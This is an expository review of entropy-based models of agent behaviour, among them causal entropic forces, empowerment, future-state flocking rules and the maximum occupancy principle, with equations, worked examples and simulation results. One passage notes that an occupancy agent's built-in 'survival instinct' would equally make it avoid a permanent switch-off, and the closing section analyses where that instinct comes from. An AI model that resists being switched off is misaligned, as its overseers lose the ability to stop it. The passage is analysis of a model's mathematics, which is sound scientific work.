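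Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, point out that research on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses entropy mainly to aid learning, while rewards remain the main driver of behaviour. The entropy bonus keeps an agent trying alternatives during training instead of settling on the first tactic that works. The success of soft actor-critic is good evidence that this bonus helps agents earn rewards, but weak evidence for the maximum occupancy principle, which proposes that entropy is enough without rewards. They derive that principle's equations in the same soft form, with the entropy of the next state in place of the reward.

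### Two meanings of "causal entropy"

Ziebart called the quantity his method maximizes "causal entropy", three years before Wissner-Gross and Freer introduced causal path entropy. In spite of the names, these are different quantities. Ziebart's is

H(A‖S) = Σₜ E[H(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)],

the sum of the uncertainties in the agent's actions, given everything that has happened up to each one. "Causal" here means that an action can depend on past and present states but not on future ones. In the 2013 paper, the word means that paths are grouped by their starting point.

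By the chain rule, the entropy of a complete record of states and actions is the sum of action entropy and transition entropy. Ziebart's quantity includes only the action entropy. If there is a single action with eight equally likely outcomes, Ziebart's quantity is zero and causal path entropy is 3 bits. If there are four actions that all lead to the same outcome, Ziebart's quantity can reach 2 bits and causal path entropy is zero. Causal path entropy is also defined for a state, whereas Ziebart's quantity is defined for a policy, and his method looks for the policy that maximizes it.

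Ziebart had a good reason to leave out the world's randomness. Suppose a player can take a guaranteed reward of 2 or bet on a fair coin that pays 4 or nothing, and α is 1. If the exponential formula covers whole paths, with the fair coin as part of the prior, the guaranteed reward has a weight of e², or 7.4, and the bet has a weight of ½e⁴ + ½e⁰, or 27.8. The player then bets 79% of the time, and the coin pays out on 98% of those bets even though it is fair. In Ziebart's version, the player controls only the action. Both actions have an expected reward of 2, so the player chooses each half of the time.

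The calculation over whole paths can be correct for an observer inferring what happened. If someone reports that a large group of these players won 3.52 each on average, maximum caliber gives exactly the figures above, and the observer can reasonably infer that most of them bet and that nearly all who bet were lucky. The same figures are useless to a player deciding whether to bet, because betting doesn't make the coin any more likely to pay out. The two versions agree when the world is deterministic, as at the fork.

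Some theories, such as active inference, use inference to choose actions. In active inference, an agent has a model of what it expects, or prefers, to observe. It infers which policies would bring those observations about and then acts on them. Kiefer describes a version in which the agent minimizes the expected cost of its policies minus the entropy of its choice among them. This is the same trade-off as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with α equal to 1 and cost as negative reward. Kiefer sees active inference, empowerment and maximum occupancy as variations on constrained entropy maximization. But active inference produces behaviour only because it gives the agent preferences and has it act on what it infers, and maximum caliber does neither for the systems it describes.

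### What a default policy takes away

*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which connects maximum caliber to the free energy principle behind active inference, notes that an observer can use plain entropy or relative entropy to a uniform reference when the number of possible states is finite. The results are the same. If there are N possible paths, the uniform reference gives each a probability of 1/N, and

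−Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1/N)) = H(p) − ln N.

The observer compares different distributions over the same N paths, so subtracting ln N from each distribution's entropy doesn't change which is best.

For an agent it can make a great deal of difference, because the number of options varies from place to place. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues work out what happens if the agent's action entropy is replaced with relative entropy to a default policy π₀ that picks each available action with equal probability. If there are |A(s)| actions in state s, each step now contributes

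−D(π‖π₀) = H(π) − ln |A(s)|,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy departs from the default. The highest possible value is zero in every state, whether it has one action or a hundred. An agent can always reach it by following the default, so it has no reason to prefer states with many actions.

At the fork, the three paths on the right now contribute ln(3 × ⅓), or zero, the same as the single path on the left. The agent turns right half the time, like the random walker. Any positive reward on the left path makes the agent more likely to turn left than right, whereas with plain entropy the reward had to exceed α ln 3.

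Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of four rooms with food in the corners. An agent that runs out of energy enters an absorbing state, where its only action is to do nothing. An agent that maximized plain action entropy kept itself fed, because starving would have left it with no choices. When the objective was relative entropy with no reward, being dead was worth as much as being alive, and the agent soon starved.

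The preference returns if the default policy has the same nine actions in every state, even the absorbing state, where eight of them are impossible. The score is then H(π) − ln 9 everywhere. Subtracting the same constant in every state doesn't change the agent's preferences, so it again prefers to stay alive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find it hard to justify a default policy that includes actions the agent cannot take. But without such a policy, the agent's apparent survival instinct depends entirely on measuring entropy in absolute terms.

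### Steering at a cost

Emanuel Todorov and Kappen developed theories of control based on relative entropy. They start from a system's passive dynamics, which describe how it moves if nobody steers it. The controller pays a cost q(s) for being in each state, plus α times the relative entropy between the steered and the passive motion. If v(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s, Todorov defines the state's desirability as z(s) = exp(−v(s)/α). The best solution satisfies

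z(s) = exp(−q(s)/α) Σ p₀(s′|s) z(s′),

where p₀ is the probability of each next state under the passive dynamics. This is a soft Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards. It is also linear in z, which makes it much easier to solve than the ordinary kind. Because the passive probabilities add up to one, a state gains nothing from having many possible successors.

In Kappen's continuous version, pushing twice as hard quadruples the penalty on control. This penalty is the relative entropy, relative to the passive dynamics, that Kappen thought might explain the 2013 force. It is lowest when the control is zero, so if every state is penalized equally, the best controller does nothing and a hanging pole stays where it is. Minimizing the control penalty therefore can't explain why the cart in the 2013 simulation lifted its pole, unless someone adds a preference for the upright position.

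With targets to aim for, however, this kind of control can lead to something very like keeping options open. Suppose a particle has to arrive at either +1 or −1 after a time T, and random noise with variance ν per unit of time jostles it along the way. Both targets are equally good. From position x, the cheapest control is a push of

u = (tanh(x/νT) − x)/T.

Near the middle, the push is toward the centre when νT is greater than 1 and toward the nearer target when νT is less than 1. If ν is 0.5, the controller holds the particle between the targets until two units of time remain, then starts pushing it toward one of them. Waiting takes less effort because the noise may carry the particle part of the way to a target. Kappen described this kind of switch, which occurs at a critical noise level, in a 2005 paper on control theory. The delay comes from the targets and the penalty on pushing, and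 the controller places no value on the number of possible futures.

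## What happens when many agents each keep their options open?

The cooperation puzzle of 2013 involved two disks, each pushed by its own causal entropic force. Flocks and crowds have far more members. Each agent's futures depend on where the others go, and the others are choosing their moves in the same way, a difficulty that does not arise with a pole on a cart. Every model of a group therefore needs an assumption about what the rest of the group will do.

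### Two doors and eight agents

Richard Mann and Roman Garnett avoided this difficulty by predicting the behaviour of the group as a whole. In the toy example of *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, eight agents each choose door A or door B. Behind one door are four further options and behind the other is only one, and nobody knows which door is which. For each of the two possible layouts, Mann and Garnett spread the agents at random over the five final options, so that each agent takes the richer door with probability 4/5. They then average over the layouts. For N agents, the probability that exactly k choose door A is

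P(k) = ½ × (number of ways to pick k agents from N) × (4ᵏ + 4ᴺ⁻ᵏ)/5ᴺ.

All eight agents choose the same door 17% of the time, compared with 0.8% if each tosses a fair coin. They split evenly between the two doors 5% of the time, compared with 27% with coin tosses.

The agents stick together in this calculation because they all face the same unknown layout, which biases all eight choices in the same direction. This makes sense for an observer who doesn't know the layout but assumes that the agents' behaviour reflects it, but less sense as a rule for agents who don't know the layout either. Mann and Garnett average the best distribution for each layout, although they present the result as the rule with the highest path entropy averaged over the layouts, which requires a different calculation. With two agents, their rule gives an average path entropy of 3.90 bits, while two independent coin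 tosses give 4 bits. Agents that couldn't tell the doors apart would therefore maximize their average path entropy by ignoring each other.

In the general version, each option leads to a randomly branching tree of further options, and some trees die out. If none do, every split of the group between the two options is equally likely, so eight agents all choose the same option about 22% of the time. If each tree has a 50% chance of dying out, this rises to 74%.

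Mann and Garnett also derive a rule for an individual who chooses last. If no trees die out and A agents have already chosen one door and B the other, the last individual picks the first door with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2). With three agents at the first door and one at the other, that is 67%. The rule is a form of Weber's law, which says that responses depend on proportions rather than absolute numbers. Mann and Garnett cite support for it from insects, fish and people, though other studies have found less proportional responses. The rule is also Laplace's formula for estimating a probability from a few observations, so an animal that treated its neighbours' choices as evidence could follow it without considering future paths.

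When trees often die out, the model also closely matches an earlier one that Ward and colleagues used for fish shoals facing a hidden threat. If each fish has a 10% chance of noticing the threat, the expected share that avoids it rises from 55% for a fish alone to 78% in a group of eight. But the model cannot represent members with conflicting preferences. Mann and Garnett see no clear reason for an individual animal to desire more entropy, and suggest instead that evolved social rules tend to produce it.

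### Chains, labyrinths and cells

Hornischer and colleagues did give each agent a drive of its own. Their agents follow the causal entropic force, estimated from sampled walks, and each agent assumes that all the others will stay where they are. In the largest simulations, 800 agents filled about a tenth of a square 80 agent diameters wide. The pattern they settled into depended on how far the imagined walks reached, measured as the average distance from start to end:

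| Reach of the imagined walks, in agent diameters | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Agents scattered at random |
| 3.2 | Short chains |
| 5.6 | Long chains that form a labyrinth |
| 7.6 | Labyrinth turning into cells |
| 10.8 | Well-formed, roughly hexagonal cells |

Hornischer and colleagues use a rough estimate to explain why agents in search of space, surprisingly, line up next to each other. If the walks reach a distance λ, the space available to an isolated agent grows as λ². Agents in a chain of length ℓ have little room along the chain but clear strips on both sides, whose area grows as ℓλ. A chain therefore offers more space than isolation once ℓ exceeds λ. As the walks lengthen further, the chains also tend to keep apart, and in a square of fixed size they eventually join into cells.

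At a quarter of the density, the walks must reach about twice as far before complex patterns appear. This suggests the change begins when the walks reach an agent's neighbours. The mutual information between neighbours' positions is close to zero until the reach is about 2 diameters, then rises and levels off at about 9.5.

These arrangements are nearly stationary, and Hornischer and colleagues did not compare them with data from animals. In their 2017 preprint, they said they had proved that "a universal physical mechanism" underlies the collective organization of information-processing organisms. In the published version of 2019, they dropped that claim and called the work a minimal model. The patterns may also differ from those that path entropy would produce, because the force comes from the radius-of-gyration estimator.

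Chains form without any foresight in Mircea Andrecut's *Entropically Driven Agents*, where agents stop while they are touching at least two others. Their structure spans the grid once they occupy about 46% of its sites, whereas agents scattered at random and left in place need about 59%. Andrecut's grid is far more crowded than the square in the other model, so the two transitions are not the same. Still, a chain-like pattern is not enough to show that agents are predicting anything.

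### Future state maximization

Charlesworth and Turner's agents move on an endless plane and have a simple form of vision. Each is a disk of radius 1 with 40 sensors arranged in a ring. A sensor reads 1 if other disks block more than half of its field of view and 0 otherwise, so an agent sees a string of 40 digits at any moment. At each step, it can go straight ahead at a speed of 8, 10 or 12, or turn 15 degrees left or right at a speed of 10.

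To choose among these five moves, the agent looks four steps ahead. Each first move opens a branch of 156 possible future positions (1 + 5 + 25 + 125). The agent works out what it would see from each position if all the other agents kept going straight at a speed of 10. In this method, called future state maximization, it counts the distinct views in each branch, makes the move whose branch has the most, and repeats the process at the next step. In Charlesworth and Turner's example with four sensors, a branch with the views 1010, 1000, 1000 and 1010 scores 2, while a branch with 1010, 1000, 1100 and 1011 scores 4.

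A branch ends wherever the agent expects to hit another disk, so expected collisions leave it with fewer future views. As a result, collisions became 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control calculation, although the disks could pass through each other.

Fifty agents following this rule formed a tight flock. Their alignment was about 0.98, on a scale where 1 means that all agents move in the same direction. Charlesworth and Turner did not instruct them to stay together or align. An agent alone on the plane would see nothing whichever way it went, so all its branches would score 1. Among close neighbours, small changes in speed or direction change which sensors are blocked. The rule can produce an orderly flock because it counts only the variety of future views, regardless of how uniform the flock is now.

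An agent with too few sensors can't tell different positions apart, while with too many, every future view is unique and the count no longer distinguishes one move from another. Salge and colleagues described the same problem for an agent able to sense all its own past actions. The rule also needs a long enough horizon, since agents in a group of 50 increasingly drifted away when they looked fewer than four steps ahead. Agents that started far apart or facing different ways broke up into smaller flocks.

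An animal is unlikely to evaluate 780 future positions before every turn. Charlesworth and Turner therefore trained a neural network on 10 million of the agents' decisions. Given only an agent's speed and its present and previous views, the network chose moves that closely reproduced the flock's motion. A brain could perhaps use a similar shortcut, but the animal then wouldn't be comparing futures when it moved, so the theory would have to explain why the shortcut evolved.

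### Entropy in place of counting

Devereux and Turner (2023), in *Environmental Path-Entropy and Collective Motion*, replaced the count of distinct views in each branch with their Shannon entropy, which also depends on how often each view occurs. Suppose two branches each have twelve future positions. In the first, one view occurs at eight positions and four other views occur once each, so the count is 5 and the entropy is 1.58 bits. In the second, four views occur three times each, so the count is 4 and the entropy is 2 bits. The new rule prefers the second branch, while the count favors the first. Despite its name, environmental path entropy is the entropy of the individual views along the paths, not of the paths themselves.

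Agents that moved fast and made moderate turns formed aligned flocks like those of birds. Other speeds and turning angles produced disordered or rotating groups, which Devereux and Turner compare to insects and fish. They also tested agents that expect their neighbours to deviate from a straight course. In groups of 250, an expected deviation of about 5 degrees per step increased alignment in the largest cluster by about 1%, which roughly halved the remaining disorder. Devereux and Turner attribute this to more accurate predictions, since actual headings in the flock varied by about that much. Order broke down when the expected deviation reached about 45 degrees, or when the agents' actual turns had a random error of only 12 degrees.

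Turley and Turner (2026), in *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, studied the conflicting preferences that Mann and Garnett had left out. Some of their 50 agents had a preferred direction, which lay to one side of the flock's course for half of these agents and to the other side for the rest. These agents maximized the entropy of their future views plus a bonus for heading the preferred way. When the preferences were weak, the flock stayed whole. Stronger preferences, wider angles between them or more agents with preferences made it break up. In some runs it split evenly between the two directions, and in others the agents with preferences left without the rest.

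Turley and Turner then added a conventional rule that aligned each agent with its four nearest neighbours. This held the flock together much better, but when the rule was too strong, it outweighed the entropy term, and the agents could split into several flocks, each well aligned. In this model, the entropy term keeps the group together, but the group copes better with disagreement when it also has the kind of alignment rule that future state maximization was supposed to make unnecessary.

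### When empowerment splits the flock

Empowerment can lead to a very different pattern. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) started from Tamás Vicsek and colleagues' standard 1995 flocking model, in which each agent turns toward the average heading of its neighbours. They had 125 such agents also steer to increase their own empowerment. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise, and a repeated calculation adjusts all the agents' action distributions until none can gain by changing its own.

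Without the extra steering, the agents all ended up heading the same way. With it, they formed two streams moving in opposite directions, and overall alignment stayed near zero. Each agent observes only its own heading. In an aligned flock, its neighbours keep turning it back to the common direction, so its own steering has less effect and its empowerment falls.

Charlesworth and Turner's agents need neighbours to provide a changing view, whereas these agents lose control of their heading when their neighbours all agree. We therefore can't predict whether agents that keep their options open will flock without specifying what they observe. Shah and colleagues also joined two pendulums with an elastic tendon and had the agent controlling each one maximize its own empowerment. A much stronger agent tended to hold itself upright and restrain the weaker one, but agents of similar strength could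 both get upright.

### Do real flocks follow such a rule?

The best case for future state maximization comes from starlings. Charlesworth and Turner found that their simulated flock's alignment was within 1% of a typical value for starlings. As in starling flocks, the distance over which agents' movements were correlated grew with flock size, which is called scale-free correlation. The agents also blocked roughly half of each other's view, and Devereux and Turner report similar agreement with some bird flocks. Charlesworth and Turner did not build these similarities into the rule. But the similarities concern overall properties of a flock, and nobody in these studies checked whether the rule predicts an actual bird's next turn. The data are also limited because, according to Turley and Turner, cameras can track individual birds in three dimensions only if the flock is sparse enough for the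 birds not to hide each other.

The simulations show only that a rule of this kind is sufficient to produce flocking. Charlesworth and Turner wrote that they were not trying to mimic a particular animal, but the University of Warwick said in its announcement that they had shown that birds flock together to have the most future options.

Many other rules are sufficient too. *Starling-Behavior-Inspired Flocking Control of Fixed-Wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm in Complex Environments* describes the classic one, which Craig Reynolds proposed in 1987: avoid nearby neighbours, stay close to them and match their velocity. Charlesworth and Turner object that such a rule can't explain why animals align or stay together, because its designer has put both in by hand. This is a fair objection, but there are other candidates for a deeper explanation:

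- In Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2024), *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, agents that act to avoid surprising observations form cohesive, moving groups without explicit rules for doing so.
- In *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents* (2020), agents learned only to find food. They formed aligned swarms when the food was far away and cohesive but unaligned ones when it was near.
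- *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (2024) compares four learning algorithms with different internal rewards. Artificial fish learned to group under all four, at least as strongly as real adult fish.

The last result most weakens any claim about a particular motive, since it suggests that many different motives produce grouping. Scale-free correlation isn't distinctive either. *Body orientation change of neighbors leads to scale-free correlation in collective motion* (2024) obtains it from a rule based on how neighbours' bodies turn. *The visual coupling between neighbours explains local interactions underlying human 'flocking'* (2022) uses a model based on what walkers can see to explain how they respond to each other in groups. This model outperformed the same researchers' earlier one, which was based on positions and velocities.

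To show that animals keep their options open, researchers would need cases where that rule and its rivals predict different movements. One such case might be a change in what an animal sees that doesn't alter its nearest neighbours' motion, because this could affect an agent that counts future views but not one that only matches its neighbours' headings. Shah and colleagues propose fitting empowerment models to records of real flocks and swarms to test whether the models explain the motion better than alignment alone, but they have not yet done so.

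## What does the maximum occupancy principle change?

The 2013 force, empowerment and the flocking rules all score an agent's possible futures and move the agent toward a higher score. None of them gives weight to how varied the agent's own behaviour is. Under the maximum occupancy principle, that variety is the whole aim. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose that animals act to "occupy" as much of the space of future paths as they can, where a path is a sequence of actions and states. In this account, food and safety matter only because an agent without them soon stops moving.

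Like Klyubin and colleagues before them, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues distrust scores that a designer has to write by hand for each task. They also doubt that rewards explain what animals do, since few people think the sole goal of life is to eat or make money, and babies babble and wave their limbs without any obvious reward.

Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) give the current statement of the theory in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*. They put one permanent objective at the top. Below it are temporary drives such as thirst, which disappears after a drink, and below those are goals such as walking to one of two wells. They want this arrangement to stop an infinite regress in which every goal needs a further goal to explain it.

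### The objective

The value of a state s under a policy π is

V(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ))].

The first entropy, action entropy, is the unpredictability of the agent's own choice. The second, transition entropy, is the unpredictability of what happens after that choice. Action entropy has a positive weight α, transition entropy has a weight β of zero or more, and γ discounts the future. The reward for each step is −α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s′|s,a). With α = 1, the action term is 2.3 nats for an action that the agent takes one time in ten, and 0.1 for one that it takes nine times in ten. The agent can't increase its reward by always choosing the rare action, because the action would then no longer be rare.

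An absorbing state has one action and one outcome, so its value is zero. Every other state has a value of at least zero, which gives rise to what Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a survival instinct.

### Why entropy?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that no other measure of occupancy meets their requirements. Let C(p) be the occupancy an agent gains when it makes a transition of probability p. They require C to depend only on p, to fall as p rises, and to be smooth. They also require additivity, which means that the expected gain from a two-step path equals the sum of the expected gains from its steps.

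Additivity rules out most candidates for C(p). For example, if C(p) = 1 − p, two tosses of a fair coin gain 1/2 each, or 1 in total, but each two-toss path has probability 1/4 and gains only 3/4. If C(p) = −ln p, each toss gains ln 2 and the two-toss path gains ln 4, which is twice as much.

In their proof, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider a process that moves with probability t to a state with n equally likely successors, and otherwise ends. Because the gain C is additive, C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n). Differentiating with respect to t shows that t × C′(t) has the same value at t as at t/n, and smoothness then makes it constant for all t between 0 and 1. So C′(t) = −k/t for some positive constant k, which gives C(p) = −k ln p, and the average of this gain is entropy, up to the factor k.

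Mutual information, the basis of empowerment, isn't additive in this way. Moreno-Bote and colleagues give a counterexample in which chance puts an agent in one of two states. In the first it picks between two actions at random, and in the second it always takes a third, so the action reveals which state the agent was in. The mutual information between the whole path of actions and the whole path of states includes this information, but the sum over separate steps does not. They regard additivity as a form of rationality because it treats every moment alike and lets an agent split a long problem into short ones.

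The theorem is sound, but it only concerns how to measure occupancy. Whether animals maximize occupancy is a separate, empirical question. The theorem also gives action entropy and transition entropy equal weight, since the probability of a transition is the product π(a|s) × p(s′|s,a). Any other weighting is an additional assumption, including the β = 0 that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use in most of their experiments, although β makes no difference in a deterministic world. And because the gain depends only on probability, it doesn't depend on whether the agent has been somewhere before. An agent that wanders at random among the same few squares gains as much per step as one that explores new squares with equally many moves to choose from.

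### From values to behaviour

The best values and the best policy satisfy the soft Bellman equations of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with the weighted transition entropy in place of the reward:

V*(s) = α ln Σₐ exp[(β H(S′|s,a) + γ E[V*(s′)])/α]

π*(a|s) = exp[(β H(S′|s,a) + γ E[V*(s′)] − V*(s))/α].

The policy is a softmax, so an action's probability grows exponentially with its value, but the best action is never certain to be chosen. Behaviour depends on α and β only through the ratio β/α. If one action leads to either of two states with equal probability, another leads to a single state, and all three states have the same value, then an agent with α = β chooses the first action twice as often as the second, while an agent with β = 0 chooses them equally often.

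An agent finds V* by repeated substitution. Suppose it has two safe moves, each of which brings it back to the same choice, and a third move that kills it. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, the equation is

V = ln(2e^{0.9V} + 1).

Starting from a guess of zero and feeding each answer back into the right-hand side gives 1.10, 1.85, 2.45 and eventually 6.94. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the same answer from any starting guess. From zero, the values can only rise, because entropy is never negative, and they stay below a fixed limit, because each step's entropy is bounded and later steps count for less. The values from any other starting guess stay between two scaled copies of this sequence, and discounting shrinks the gap between the copies to zero.

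In the example, the agent picks the fatal move with probability e^{−6.94}, or about once in a thousand choices. With four safe moves instead of two, it would pick the fatal move about once in a million choices, and with only one safe move, 16% of the time. The agent avoids the fatal move more reliably when it has more future entropy to lose. The same arithmetic applies if the third move is a permanent switch-off. Because a softmax gives every available action some probability, Moreno-Bote and colleagues overstate the principle when they describe it as explicitly excluding transitions to terminal states.

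### What differs from the 2013 force

Wissner-Gross and Freer left the effect of the force itself out of the futures they considered. Under the maximum occupancy principle, the agent's policy is part of what it maximizes, so the calculation uses the futures that its own behaviour will produce. This is why an occupancy agent would still sometimes turn left at the fork described earlier.

Value also accumulates over the whole future. An occupancy agent with γ = 0.99 looks roughly 100 steps ahead, giving later steps gradually less weight, whereas the 2013 force counts everything up to the horizon τ and nothing after it. The agent will give up variety now for more later, for instance by walking straight to food.

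Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe causal entropic forces as a special case of their objective, with a fixed horizon and entropy measured only at the final state. The 2013 paper instead defines entropy over whole paths, though its simulations may in practice have measured how widely sampled motion spread, which is closer to that description.

The new objective has the same flatness that Kappen found in the old one. If β is zero, every state offers n actions and nothing is absorbing, then every state is worth α ln n/(1 − γ) and the best policy is to act at random. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that their agent is a random walker in open space. All its more interesting behaviour comes from places where its actions are restricted, and the designer decides where those are. In their grid worlds, an agent in the middle of a room has nine actions (eight directions and staying put), but an agent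 in a corner has only four because it can't choose to move into a wall. If it could bump into the wall without effect, it would have nine actions everywhere. When the researchers fixed the number at nine in all living states, the agent's behaviour changed.

### Four rooms, and a cat

The first test uses the four-room world described earlier, with food in the corners. Each room measures five by five squares, and the agent burns one unit of energy per step and can store up to 100. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared an occupancy agent with a random walker and with a reward agent, which received a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive and a tiny bonus for food. They made the reward agent act at random 45% of the time to vary its behavior, the level at which it still survived as long as the occupancy agent.

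Over runs of 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent entered all four rooms and visited every square unless food was very poor. The reward agent spent most of its time near one food source, and the random walker died early. When its energy was low, the occupancy agent headed for food with almost no variation. Shrinking its energy store made it eat more often, much as increasing the weight on a food reward does for an ordinary learning agent.

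In the second world, the agent is a mouse with a home that a cat can't enter. Outside, there is one food source and an obstacle to run around. The cat tends to move toward the mouse, and the mouse dies if they meet. The occupancy agent often lured the cat around the obstacle and then took the unguarded food. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a reward agent with the same average lifespan went clockwise on up to 90% of its circuits. When it had plenty of energy, the occupancy agent ran from the cat, but when it was close to starving, it risked capture to reach the food.

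A short formula produces these lively behaviours, but the 90% figure follows almost directly from how the two agents choose. A reward maximizer takes the better route however small the advantage, while a softmax agent splits its choices between routes of nearly equal value. The experiment shows that the formula produces the variety it maximizes, but not whether a real mouse varies its escapes for that reason.

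Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite work on mice exploring an open arena without rewards as possible evidence from animals. The mice release dopamine spontaneously, and when a burst coincides with a movement such as rearing or running, the mouse becomes more likely to repeat that movement and its next movements become more varied. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that the dopamine may signal how surprising an action is, which is the −ln π(a|s) term in their objective. But they report that the bursts coincide with movements at random, which is hard to reconcile with dopamine tracking how unlikely each movement was.

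### When the world is noisy

With β above zero, an agent is also rewarded for the entropy of events it doesn't control. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so any action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. In the middle of an ordinary room, choosing evenly among nine actions earns 2.20 nats. In the middle of the noisy room, the agent earns the same 2.20 nats even though its choices have no effect, and the random movement adds 2.20β, for a total of 2.86 when β = 0.3.

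The agent spent more time in the noisy room when β was higher, as this calculation suggests. But it spent less time there as γ approached 1, because an agent in that room can't reliably get to food, and a far-sighted agent gives more weight to the danger of starving. Whether the noise attracts or repels the agent therefore depends on both β and γ. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, since people also like noise under some conditions. But the flexibility also makes the theory harder to refute unless someone measures β and γ independently.

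Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a more extreme case, the "grand roulette". A gambler who maximizes occupancy finds a wheel with a vast number of possible bets and plays it forever. With a thousand bets, each spin gives 6.9 nats of action entropy, over three times as much as choosing among nine directions. Setting β to zero doesn't stop the gambler from playing, because choosing a bet adds action entropy even if all the bets lead to the same result. Moreno-Bote and colleagues also list such paradoxes for rival theories. An agent that minimizes surprise would shut itself in a dark room with food and water, and one that seeks information might never stop watching a television that shows only static.

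### The cart, the pole and the quadruped

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle on a cart and pole. The agent could push the cart hard or gently in either direction, or do nothing, and it died if the pole tipped more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. An agent rewarded with 1 for each step it stayed alive kept the pole close to upright, as the 2013 causal entropic force and empowerment had done. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side through a wide range of angles and used most of the track, behavior the researchers call dancing.

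They then made pushes fail with probability η on the right half of the track. Agents with a larger β spent more time there, which in some cases shortened their lives significantly. Agents with β = 1 spent the most time there at an intermediate failure rate. The transition entropy a push adds is highest, at 0.69 nats, when it fails half of the time, and drops to zero when it always fails, because the result is then certain. Agents with β = 0 avoided the unreliable side more as η increased.

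The most demanding test was a simulated four-legged robot with a continuous range of movements. Nobody can solve the Bellman equation exactly for such a body, so Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained neural networks with soft actor-critic, setting all rewards to zero. Falling over or raising the torso too high counted as death. The robot learned to stay on its feet and walk, and sometimes jumped or spun. A reward-maximizing agent with a matched lifespan mostly stayed near its starting point and often hardly moved.

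With an energy store and a single food source, the occupancy robot went straight to the food and, once fed, wandered off in various directions. It reached the food faster than the reward robots, though Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues left one reward robot out of that comparison because it often failed to arrive. When they added random disturbances to half of the arena, robots with β = 0 ignored the weakest disturbances and avoided the stronger ones, which could knock them over. Raising β drew the robots back toward the disturbed half. The experiments used only five trained agents of each kind, but they show that the principle works beyond small grids.

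### Against empowerment and active inference

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested agents based on rival theories in the simulated environments they used for their own. In the four rooms, an empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, it held the pole nearly upright with constant small corrections. An active inference agent minimizes expected free energy, so it favours states close to a preferred distribution. It visited only a small part of the rooms and also kept the pole from tilting far.

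The comparison was uneven. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead in the rooms and three on the cart, where each step lasted 0.2 seconds, and greedily moved to the neighbouring state with the highest score. The occupancy agent optimized over its whole discounted future. Greedy, short-horizon empowerment is common practice, but we can't tell from these results how much of the difference came from the objective and how much from planning further ahead. The agents were also judged on the variety of their behaviour, which only the occupancy agent was trying to maximize.

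Kiefer raises two further objections. First, the agents could see everything in their worlds, so the part of active inference that seeks out information had no effect. Second, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' proof that the active inference agent's best policy is deterministic covers only agents that minimize expected free energy alone. In the version Kiefer describes, the objective also includes the entropy of the agent's choice among policies, so some variety remains.

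*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) describes an agent in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, eight moves apart. At each step, a full source empties with probability 0.2, and an empty one refills with the same probability. The agent can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it. After leaving a full source, it should be 80% sure that the food is still there one step later, 68% sure after two steps and 54% sure after five. The agent's policy depends on these beliefs as well as on its position and energy.

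The occupancy agent roamed when it had more than about 15 of its maximum 30 units of energy, and headed for food when it had less. The active inference agent had an adjustable setting for how strictly it followed its best option. At strict settings it lived longest, an average of 4,883 steps at the strictest, but it spent nearly all its time on one food source. For a fairer comparison, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose the setting at which its lifespan and the randomness of its choices were similar to the occupancy agent's:

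| | Occupancy agent | Active inference agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

This is the best evidence so far that the two objectives lead to different behaviour, because greater randomness or a longer life can't explain the gap. But it depends on the size of the penalty for dying. The active inference agent gives running out of energy a preference of one in a million, which implies a penalty of −ln(10⁻⁶)/(1 − 0.99), or about 1,382. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the penalty at 100, because at 1,382 the agent became almost deterministic, living far longer but using a much smaller part of the grid. The lower penalty therefore helped the active inference agent explore but hurt its chances of survival, and the claim that only the occupancy agent combines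 the two well depends on that setting.

Empowerment was again at a disadvantage. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote limited it to a horizon of five steps because of the computation required, so an agent at one food source couldn't take the other into account. The agent stayed near one source, but a longer horizon might have changed that.

### Does the principle assume survival?

Kiefer's main objection concerns the origin of the survival instinct. An occupancy agent avoids death because death has zero entropy in the model. But when a real animal dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, its parts disperse, and entropy goes up. Kiefer argues that an agent that truly maximized entropy should therefore be drawn to death. The model avoids this result only because it separates the agent's actions from everything else, so losing the ability to act counts as losing entropy. He concludes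 that the principle contains a hidden constraint that the agent must continue to exist, which active inference makes explicit as a preference for the conditions the agent expects to live in.

How much this matters depends on β. Suppose a living agent has nine actions whose results are certain, worth 2.20 nats per step. A dead one has no choices, but its remains move at random to one of 20 states at each step, which is worth β times ln 20, or 3.00β nats. If β is above about 0.73, being dead is worth more than being alive. If β is zero, as in most of the experiments, being dead is worth nothing, however many states the remains can reach. The agent then avoids death only because the model gives actions to the living and none to the dead, as Kiefer claims.

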